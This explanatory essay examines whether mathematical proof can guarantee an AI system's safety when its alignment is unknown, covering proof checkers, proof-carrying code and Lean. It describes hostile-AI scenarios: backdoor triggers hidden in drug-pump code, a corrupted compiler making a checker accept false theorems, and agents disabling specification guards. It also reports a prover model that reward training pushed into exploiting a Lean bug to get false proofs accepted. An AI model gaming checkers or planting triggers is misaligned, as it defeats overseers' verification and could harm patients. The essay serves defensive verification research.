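# Whether mathematical proof can guarantee safety when an AI system's alignment is unknown

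## The claim, and what a safety proof consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program or machine will behave. Testing checks a program on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. By 2000 engineers routinely used automated provers to check chip designs, and programmers have since proved, with enormous effort, that a whole operating-system kernel behaves as intended. Since at least 2013 some researchers have wanted to extend the method to artificial intelligence, especially to systems whose *alignment status* (whether they pursue what their developers or users intend) is unknown.

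Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, state the idea most boldly. They want people to demand a safety proof from an AI system before acting on its recommendations, and they hold that such proofs can be "validated independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) This independence claim rests on the facts that no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is, and that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI write both the program and the proof. People keep control of the specification, with AI help in drafting it, and the AI never writes the checker.

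In a later comment on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro explained his claim more narrowly: if a system really does guarantee a property, there is a proof that it does, and making that proof explicit has many benefits where this is practical. He denied that formal methods can deliver every safety property someone might want.

### Why it appeals to people who doubt training and testing

Developers align language models mostly by training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer builds a model of what people prefer and uses it to tune the AI's answers. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this improves behaviour, but argue that it makes bad behaviour rare rather than impossible, and that an adversary will search for the rare cases. Careful training at one laboratory also does not restrict what others do. The weights of one Meta model leaked within a week of its release to academics,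 and an anonymous hacker turned another open model into a bot with the stated goal of destroying humanity.

Testing can miss failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Longer testing might have caught those failures. It is much less clear that testing could catch a system that recognises the test and behaves well until it ends (researchers call this deceptive alignment), or a backdoor that someone has hidden cryptographically.

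So a developer could have a safe system and no way of knowing that it is safe. *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) gives the example of an AI that learns human morality by reinforcement learning. It might be safe, but it is hard to see what would make anyone confident enough to deploy it responsibly. Proof is appealing here because its value as evidence does not depend on its author's honesty. Even a deceptive system that can behave well on demand cannot validly derive a false statement from true premises.

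### What a proof checker does

A *formal proof* is a sequence of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Take two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions on them:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The theorem is that no choice of x and y meets all four conditions. If x is false, y must be true to meet condition 1, but then condition 2 fails. If x is true, y must be true to meet condition 3, but then condition 4 fails.

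In the format Philipp uses, each step of the proof lists, in order, the conditions it relies on, so a program can confirm the step without searching. Security tools reduce real questions to whether a set of conditions has a solution, and "no solution" can mean that no path of attack exists. Nobody can confirm that answer just by looking at it, but a machine can check an attached proof line by line.

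The program that does so is the *proof checker*. It is *sound* if it accepts only statements that follow from the axioms, the assumptions from which the proof starts. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle combine a checker with tools for writing proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that programmers keep the checker small so that people can audit it. The proofs themselves may be so long that nobody will ever read them.

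### What the theorem is about

A safety proof shows that a system meets its *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification can be weak or strong. The Computing Research Association article *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) contrasts proving that a program never crashes with proving that it follows a mathematical rule from inputs to outputs.

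The *world model* is the formal description of the system's surroundings that the proof takes as given. Proving "This program never writes outside its own memory" requires only a model of the machine that runs the program, while proving "This action injures nobody" requires a model of what actions do to people.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. In Philipp's system, AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code, and no human reviews the code or the proofs. His list of what people must still trust includes the core of the proof assistant, several compilers, the programs that read input files, and the human review of specifications. He sets aside attacks on the hardware and the operating system. The AI agents are not supposed to be on the list, which is what the independence claim means in practice. However,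 the tools that stop agents from editing a specification run under the agents' own user account, and Philipp concedes that they would not stop an agent that deliberately disabled them.

Dalrymple and colleagues built a general framework out of these parts and named it *guaranteed safe AI*. A system qualifies if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together supply a quantitative guarantee about it. The definition sets a requirement for each component:

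- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides an assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case this is a proof; otherwise it may be a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on one with more computation.
- The world model covers every future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible errs on the side of including too much.

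Specifications and world models range from none at all to very ambitious. The framework does not restrict how developers produce the AI or require that anyone be able to interpret it, so the independence claim applies here too.

### From an accepted proof to an unharmed person

One of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the screening of DNA and similar molecules before a laboratory makes them. An AI system has to verify that the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Suppose the AI supplies a proof and the checker accepts it. Before anyone can conclude that the sequence will harm nobody, all of the following have to hold:

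1. The proof is valid.
2. The theorem is true of the model.
3. The real molecule, the real machine and their surroundings behave as the model describes.
4. The specification excludes the harm in question.
5. Nothing acts outside the check.

The proof's validity is the only part of the argument that is purely mathematical, and no fact about the AI can change it. Confirming that validity requires a sound checker running on a working computer. If the proof is valid, the theorem holds of the model as long as the axioms do, which depends on somebody having written the model down correctly. The rest of the argument lies outside the formal system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) repeats Smith's 1985 observation that a proof relates a system to a model of it, not the model to the world.

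That gap is very wide in the DNA case, because somebody has to know what the sequence would do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends the objection to physics, chemistry and biology in general, arguing that they have nothing like complete symbolic rules and that a prover would also need accurate data about initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems fair, but a guarantee also needs those beliefs to be accurate.

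Even with a perfect model, the specification could omit a harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives an example in which an AI agent's recorded payment stays within budget but the service charges additional fees. Similarly, a DNA specification that covered only infectious agents would let a toxin through. And if a second synthesis machine has no checker, the theorem about the first machine remains true but doesn't protect anyone from the second.

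Other authors divide the chain differently but reach a similar conclusion. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe, beginning with a sound verifier, and notes that the proof establishes none of them. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) list three ways their own verified software could fail: the proof may not go through, a real effect may bypass the interface they modelled, or the formal policy may not capture the intended safety policy. Their verification tool reports a failed proof but cannot detect a bypass or a badly chosen policy.

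### The AI, its output, or its surroundings

The value of a guarantee also depends on whether the proof is about the AI itself, one of its outputs, or the infrastructure it acts on.

A proof about the AI itself would show that the system never does some forbidden thing, whatever its input. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the inner workings of large neural networks are suited to such proofs, and they expect that the powerful verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. In an early talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. An automated tool studied a neural network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The theorem is about the extracted program,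 so the original network's alignment stops mattering only if people run the program instead.

Proofs about single outputs (a piece of code, a design, an action) are more modest and much further along. The standard case is proof-carrying code, a program that arrives with a proof that it obeys the receiver's policy. Tegmark (2025), a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, gives success rates of 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language, for AI systems that had to write both a program and its proof. The agents in Philipp's 2026 project wrote entire verified checkers. Engineers can use the same arrangement outside software. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) treats AI as an "untrusted generator" whose work goes forward only if it passes a deterministic check. In its study of a wing spar, the check covers the measurable geometry of the design, and human engineers judge whether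 the part is otherwise adequate. A successful check guarantees only that one output has the specified properties, and the generator may be as hostile as it was before.

Moon and Varshney verified a software layer through which an AI agent reads files and calls tools. They modeled the AI as an unspecified procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, so the proof assumes nothing about what the AI wants or how capable it is. They proved that for every such action, the layer reads only files inside a set workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. This is a stronger kind of independence than the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence, which concerns the author of a proof. But the proof doesn't cover lying or manipulation, because these depend on the meaning of the AI's words, which rules about file access and tool calls don't address.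 The guarantee also fails if the agent can affect the world other than through the layer.

Tegmark and Omohundro would go much further and have DNA synthesisers, drones and computer chips operate only with a proof of safety. Secure hardware would enforce these rules, which they call provable contracts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI. According to the agenda, this should secure large parts of that infrastructure but cannot eliminate all risks.

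### Two warnings from 2013

Omohundro sketched much of the programme ten years before the independence claim. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) argued that autonomous systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and proposed using formal methods to build "provably safe but limited" ones. Such a system might run only on specified hardware and shut down reliably under specified conditions. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) proposed that each safe system would then help construct the proofs for a more powerful successor, much as a wooden form supports a stone arch until it can stand.

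Later that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained why proofs of this kind fall short of certainty. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) starts with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages encrypted with his system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians believe to be hard. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, a possibility that the formal account of security had left out.

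A MIRI post says no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because the specification may miss something people care about and the proof may contain a mistake. Machine checking greatly reduces the second risk. The post reproduces a 2005 comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Machine checking does not reduce the first risk, but MIRI still wanted proofs, arguing that an advanced AI with one "might work" and an advanced AI without one "definitely won't work".

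Omohundro (2013) warns in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would seek out states in which the model describes physical reality wrongly. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. But an error rate measured in ordinary operation is a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong when a system is searching for its errors.

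Omohundro's 2013 remedy was to design systems that "want" to obey their constraints, in addition to proving from outside that the constraints hold. What a system wants doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, which is all the 2023 independence claim requires. But its wants can matter a great deal once it acts in a world that the proof's model only approximates.

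## Why a proof can be checked without trusting its author

A reader can ignore where a formal proof came from and still find out whether it is valid.

### Soundness holds for every author

The independence claim is clearest as a statement about texts. Suppose a checker takes a text p and a statement S, and either accepts or rejects p as a proof of S. The checker is sound if the following holds:

*For every text p and every statement S, if the checker accepts p as a proof of S, then S follows from the axioms.*

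This definition does not depend on who wrote the text. "Every text" includes anything that could be written by a student, a random process, or a superintelligent system that has spent years studying the checker, so hostile authors require no separate argument.

The checker accepts a line of a proof only if it is an axiom or if one of the permitted rules produces it from earlier lines. If those earlier lines follow from the axioms, so does any line the rules produce from them. The first line must be an axiom, because no lines come before it. Each later line is either an axiom or produced from lines that follow from the axioms, so it follows from them too. The last line, S, therefore follows from the axioms no matter who wrote the proof.

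The words "for every" do a lot of work. Suppose somebody had shown only that 99.9% of the proofs a checker had accepted so far were valid. That would be a fact about the people who had submitted proofs so far, and a hostile AI could go looking for texts like the other 0.1%. For a sound checker there are none to find. (Real checkers are programs and have had bugs, so whether a particular one is sound is a further question.)

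A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, even from an uncooperative AI. But if the checker rejects a text, S may still be true, because the author may have made a mistake or withheld a proof it could have supplied. An accepted proof shows that S follows from the axioms, not that S is true. If the axioms contradict each other, every statement follows from them, so the receiver must never let the author choose them.

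### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols that a program can check in a single pass. A program could also in principle find a proof by trying every string in turn, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and interesting proofs are usually much longer.

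Their example is a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs in which the basic operation is substituting expressions into axioms and earlier theorems. The checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in ZFC, the standard set theory, which can encode almost all of mathematics. The program mechanically carries out each substitution the author specified, compares the result with what the proof requires at that point, and stops if they differ, so the author's persuasiveness can't affect the outcome.

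Finding a proof is the part that takes talent. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system called GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Both systems relied on neural networks, but nobody had to understand or trust the networks to know that the accepted proofs were valid.

The exponential figure describes blind search, and nobody has ruled out a fast general method of finding proofs. Ruling one out would settle the P versus NP problem, one of the main open questions in computer science. The independence claim doesn't depend on the answer, because the 300 lines of Python would be just as reliable if somebody discovered a fast method.

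A proof can be checked without trusting its author only if the author writes out every step. Ordinary mathematical papers leave out steps that an expert can fill in, so the reader has to find the missing steps as well as check the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee used the difference between finding and checking to let a computer run programs from strangers. An operating system has full access to the machine, and users sometimes want it to run their own code inside that protected area for speed. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to Necula's 1998 thesis, but Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already set out the scheme and measured it:

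1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This consists of a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a *precondition*, which is what the receiver promises will be true when the program starts.
2. The author writes a program, uses the procedure to work out the statement, and proves it.
3. The author sends the program and the proof together.
4. The receiver applies the procedure again, to the program that actually arrived. The resulting statement is the *proof obligation*.
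5. The receiver checks that the proof establishes the obligation, and if it does, runs the program.

The receiver derives the obligation by working backwards from the program's last instruction. Each memory read adds the condition that the program is allowed to read that address, each write adds the condition that it is allowed to write there, and each branch splits the condition into two cases. When the receiver reaches the first instruction, it has collected every condition that must hold for the program to run safely. The obligation is that the precondition implies all of these conditions, whatever values the registers and memory hold at the start.

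One of Necula and Lee's examples uses a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. They wrote a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word when this is allowed. In simplified form, the proof must show that both words are readable and that, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. They deliberately had the program calculate the new value before checking whether it may store it, which is somewhat roundabout. The checker still accepted the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

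The proof obligation concerns an idealised processor that halts at any forbidden memory access. A valid proof shows that the program never triggers such a halt. The program will therefore behave the same way on the real processor, which doesn't check memory accesses, and the receiver can run it without adding those checks.

The receiver needs no signature or other evidence of where the program came from, even if someone could tamper with the package on the way. If someone alters the program, its obligation will very likely change and the old proof won't fit. If they alter the proof, it will probably be invalid or prove something else. If they alter both so that the new proof establishes the new obligation, the altered program also obeys the policy.

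The main experiment concerned packet filters, small programs that look at each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. The policy let a filter read only the message and a small scratch area of memory, and write only to the scratch area. It also ruled out backward jumps, so that every filter must finish, and changes to reserved registers. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

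| Messages the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages using the internet protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP messages from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup messages between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Messages to one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The sizes are for the whole package, in which the proof was about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy, which is thousands of times as long as checking took. The prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic. That is harmless as long as the receiver decides which facts to accept as axioms.

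The filters needed no safety checks while running, so they were about ten times as fast as those of the standard system, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs. After about 1,200 messages, or little more than a second of traffic on the network measured, the TCP filter had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

These programs are tiny, and the policy was modest. It didn't require a filter to select the right messages, so a filter that discarded every message would have passed. But the experiment showed that the whole arrangement can work on real machine code from an author the receiver has no reason to trust.

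### Keeping the checker small

Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. They represented proofs in a logical language where checking a proof means checking that each expression has the right type, much as a compiler rejects code that adds a number to a name. They argue that the rules are simple enough for a programmer who distrusts the public checker to write another.

Proof assistants are far larger, but their designers have found ways to avoid having to trust the whole program.

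One way to check a proof without trusting its author is the LCF approach, named after a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only a small set of functions, corresponding to the rules of the logic, can create one. Anyone can build an enormous and unreliable search procedure on top, but it has to call those functions to produce a theorem. If the procedure makes a logical mistake, it produces no theorem rather than a false one. The proof assistant Isabelle follows this design.

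A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the Automath project in the late 1960s. In Rocq and Lean, whatever procedures a user runs must produce a full proof object, which a checking program called the kernel then checks. A recipient can also check the proof object with a different program, written by different people.

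A complete proof object seems especially useful when the generator may be hostile, because it is only data and the receiver can check it without running the AI's code. A classic LCF system doesn't need to keep the proof once it has the theorem, so a receiver who wanted to confirm the result would have to rerun the AI's search code. Lean files usually contain instructions for building a proof, so a cautious receiver would build it on an isolated machine, export the finished object and check that elsewhere.

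### A drug pump

In a hypothetical example, a hospital asks an AI to write the code for a drug pump. Once a minute, the code receives a request for some amount of the drug and commands a dose. The hospital's specification is that the code commands at most 10 ml in any 60 consecutive minutes. The hospital also supplies the precondition that requests are never negative and that the record of past doses is all zeros when the pump starts.

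The AI proposes this rule:

*dose = the smaller of (the request) and (10 ml − the total of the last 59 minutes)*

If the pump has commanded 8 ml over the last 59 minutes and a nurse requests 5 ml, the code commands 2 ml.

Necula and Lee's filters had no loops, which kept their proofs simple. The pump's code runs indefinitely, so nobody could prove it safe by following each path to the end. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the code. Here the invariant is that no dose so far is negative and that the doses from the last 60 minutes add up to at most 10 ml.

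*Base case.* Before the first minute every recorded dose is zero, so none is negative and the total is 0 ml.

*Inductive step.* Suppose the invariant holds after the previous minute, and let H be the total dose over the last 59 minutes. These are the latest 60 minutes without the oldest one, and leaving out a dose that isn't negative cannot raise the total. So H is at most 10 ml, and the remaining allowance, 10 − H, is at least zero. The new dose is the smaller of the request and this allowance. Both are at least zero, so the new dose is too. It is also at most 10 − H, so the new 60-minute total is at most H + (10 − H) = 10 ml, and the invariant still holds.

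By induction, it holds after every minute, whatever the sequence of requests. The condition about negative numbers is necessary for the proof. If a request of −5 ml got through, the code would record a dose of −5 ml and could then command 15 ml within the hour while its running total was only 10 ml.

Suppose the AI wants to cause overdoses. It could write code that looks back 58 minutes instead of 59, which a reviewer might easily miss. This code can command 10 ml in one minute and another 10 ml 59 minutes later, for a total of 20 ml within a 60-minute period. The hospital derives the proof obligation from the code it received, and the inductive step fails for this code because the calculation omits the oldest dose in the period. The AI can write "it follows that the total is at most 10 ml" and surround it with pages of plausible argument, but the checker rejects the proof because no rule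 produces that line.

The AI could instead send the faulty code with the valid proof for the correct code, but that proof doesn't establish what must be proved about the faulty code. Or it could hide a trigger in the code, so that it commands 50 ml whenever the request is exactly 7.313 ml. A tester would be very unlikely to try that number. But the proof has to cover every request, so it would have to show that H + 50 is at most 10 when H is at least zero, which is false.

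The AI is left with code for which the obligation is true. Such code might be clumsy, or the AI might have written it with the worst of intentions, but it will not command more than 10 ml in 60 minutes if the precondition holds and the machine runs it correctly. (Whether that limit is enough to keep a patient safe is a question about the specification.)

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have recently had to decide how far to trust proofs from an AI on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an unreleased model, including Lean versions of many of the proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that covered roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late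 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

A reader can run Lean to check whether a formalised theorem follows from Lean's axioms. Lean can also list the axioms behind the theorem, which would expose an extra assumption or a skipped step. The reader doesn't need to trust OpenAI or the model, or even understand the proof, but does need to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they match the claim in the manuscript. The check doesn't cover any part of the manuscript that the Lean file leaves out.

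Experts have to read the unformalised results, as they would any ordinary mathematical claim. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. The commentator thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that these three had no Lean proofs. That would make sense, because the checker normally rejects a formal proof at the step where a wrong sign matters, and no later theorem can use the result until somebody repairs it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify hypotheses.

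The unformalised results may still be mostly correct. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean verification. thezvi argues that plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more by now if the model's own checking were poor. This is reasonable evidence if the model is trying to be right, but much weaker evidence if it is trying to plant errors that experts would overlook. An accepted Lean proof would be equally strong evidence in either case.

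Reading the manuscripts is also slow. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). When an AI finds an informal proof, checking it may well take longer than finding it. Readers cope partly by judging the author. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a sensible way to deal with informal proofs from strangers, but a reader of a formal proof doesn't need to judge its author.

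OpenAI had been stricter two months earlier, on 1 August, when it released ten results, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should likewise have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, for the model's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, OpenAI said finding the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took another 17. If those figures are typical, the extra time is small compared with the benefit of a formal proof.

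### The author and the statement

A formal proof can still mislead people if its author helps choose the statement being proved. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. In mathematics, the worst outcome may be a valid answer to a question nobody cares about, but a safety proof of the wrong statement could get someone hurt.

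The mistake doesn't have to be deliberate. Reservoir's page for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, encourages contributors to fix statements that do not express the intended problem. Another Lean project, TauCetiProject, uses AI reviewers to search for such statements and for vacuous ones, which are true only because they rule nothing out or apply to nothing. Suppose the AI had drafted the pump's precondition and accidentally included two requirements that no request could meet at once. Any claim about the pump, including the 10 ml limit, would then have a short, valid proof, whatever its code did.

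So Tegmark and Omohundro have good reason to keep the specification in human hands. The independence claim is that, once the receiver has fixed the axioms and the statement S, a sound checker's acceptance means that S follows from those axioms, whoever wrote the proof and for whatever purpose. It does not cover whether S was the right statement to prove, or whether the terms in S mean what the people relying on it think they mean.

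## How the proof checker itself can fail

A proof's guarantee is independent of the AI's alignment only if the checker is sound, and real checkers are programs that can have bugs. A mathematician who finds a bug usually reports it, but a hostile AI would have good reason not to. An AI whose training rewards accepted proofs may also learn to exploit the bug without any hostile purpose.

The usual way to show that a checker is unsound is to get it to accept a proof of *False*. In Lean and Rocq, False is a statement that should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. A generator that could prove False could also "prove" that the hospital's drug pump never exceeds 10 ml an hour, whatever the pump's code does.

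### From the axioms to the chip

When Lean accepts a proof, the trusted base behind that result has at least six parts:

1. *The logic.* Lean's axioms and rules must not contradict one another. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any assurance has to come from outside. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large sets, is consistent.
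2. *The kernel.* This program must apply the rules correctly in every case, including cases that no honest user would ever write.
3. *The reading and display of the statement.* People read text, but the kernel checks an internal expression that Lean makes from the text. A Lean file can change Lean's syntax while Lean is reading it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that a file's author can therefore make an ordinary-looking theorem mean something else entirely.
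4. *The compiler.* It has to translate the kernel's source code faithfully into machine instructions.
5. *The operating system.* It has to run the right program and stop other programs from changing that program's memory.
6. *The chip.* It has to execute every instruction correctly, even if somebody tampers with it physically.

The compiler and the operating system are far larger than the kernel, and nobody has read all of their code. A generator that can only submit text has few ways to interfere with them, but it has many more if the receiver runs its code. A Lean file is code, and Lean can carry out arbitrary actions while processing it, so someone who opens a stranger's proof in the normal way may be giving the stranger control of the machine.

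Someone who has read every line of the kernel's source code could still be running a corrupted kernel. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the alteration. So the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both alterations from the source, but every compiler that people build from the clean source with the corrupted compiler is corrupted too. If the target is a proof checker instead of the login program, an auditor could approve the source code and still end up with a checker that accepts a false theorem of the attacker's choice. The attack requires access to the compiler. A generator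 that only submits proofs doesn't have that access, but an AI that also writes software for the organisation running the checker might.

### A bug that training found

The first well-documented case of an AI getting false proofs past Lean seems to have involved no hostility. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write Lean proofs. DeepSeek had trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when Lean accepted a proof. It reported solving 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems stated in Lean, far more than anyone had solved before.

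Jiang (2025) started a thread titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum to discuss the result. Within a day, Wang Jingting, a participant, noticed that two proofs in DeepSeek's paper didn't seem to prove anything nontrivial. Another participant, Jason Rute, added that the proof he looked at ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

Both proofs used a command that searches Lean's library for a helpful result. If the search fails, the command fills the gap with a placeholder so the user can keep working, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, a certain kind of error elsewhere in the proof made Lean abandon the theorem before it reached the kernel, without giving the warning. Because Lean reported no problem, DeepSeek's software counted the proof as a success.

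Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reported at least three affected proofs, including one from the miniF2F benchmark and two PutnamBench solutions by the smaller model. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give the same count and report that Lean 4.20 fixed the bug. The kernel made no mistake, because it never checked these proofs, so the mathematician Patrick Massot objected when Rute initially called this a soundness bug, a term that refers to the kernel. The distinction helps developers locate the fault, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who had relied on the result.

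Rute went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run:

- Building the files in the normal way would not have caught the problem.
- Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel would have missed it too, because Lean had stored no proof to replay.
- Asking Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem would have caught it, though for an unexpected reason: Lean would have replied that the theorem did not exist.

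Another participant, Auguste Poiroux, reran all the published miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.9 with his own tool and at first found nothing wrong, because the tool relied on the same missing warning.

The smaller model seems to have used the trick systematically. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this may be why it beat a model almost a hundred times its size on some problems involving cardinal numbers. DeepSeek had presented that success as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and in a sense it was. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely, and a false proof that Lean accepted earned the same reward as a valid one. Training could therefore produce this behavior without any knowledge of the bug or intent to deceive.

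The same behavior appeared a year later. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the smaller model on PutnamBench's 659 problems and audited the axioms behind every apparent success. They used Lean 4.15, which also predated the fix. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 false successes from simple sampling and 11 from tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. They don't attribute the false successes to the search method, but both methods produced more of them with more attempts.

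Like DeepSeek's model, the prover in *NanoProof* (2026) found incorrect proofs that passed, in this case 12 on miniF2F's validation problems. They passed because the software it used to run Lean one step at a time wasn't sending the results to the kernel. That software now does so, and *NanoProof* checked its final proofs directly in Lean.

These failures weaken the independence claim largely regardless of whether the AI system is aligned. Any process that searches hard for texts a checker accepts will also find the checker's errors if they are easier to find than proofs. A developer who trains a generator against a flawed checker therefore rewards it for finding the flaws.

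### Checking a proof from a stranger

The Lean Language Reference now treats checker failure as a security problem. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

It recommends the tool comparator for such proofs. The receiver writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the generator's file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to stop code from affecting the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs that data through Lean's kernel and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

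This restores the condition, assumed in the independence claim, that the checker receives only a text. The generator can no longer change what the statement means or tamper with the kernel while it runs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the 2025 bug as one that comparator doesn't address, but comparator has to find the expected theorem in the exported data, so it should detect when the theorem is missing.

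The receiver still has to trust the logic, the kernel, comparator's own code and the sandbox. The sandboxing program has a vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix, and TauCetiProject's instructions for comparator include a workaround. An older copy of comparator's documentation, on Ecosyste.ms, also says that the receiver must not have compiled the generator's file beforehand, because doing so could have altered the trusted statement.

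### Bugs that people found with the help of AI

AI has also helped people find bugs in the kernel itself. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a hostile program make the kernel accept any theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), which announced the fix, the hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

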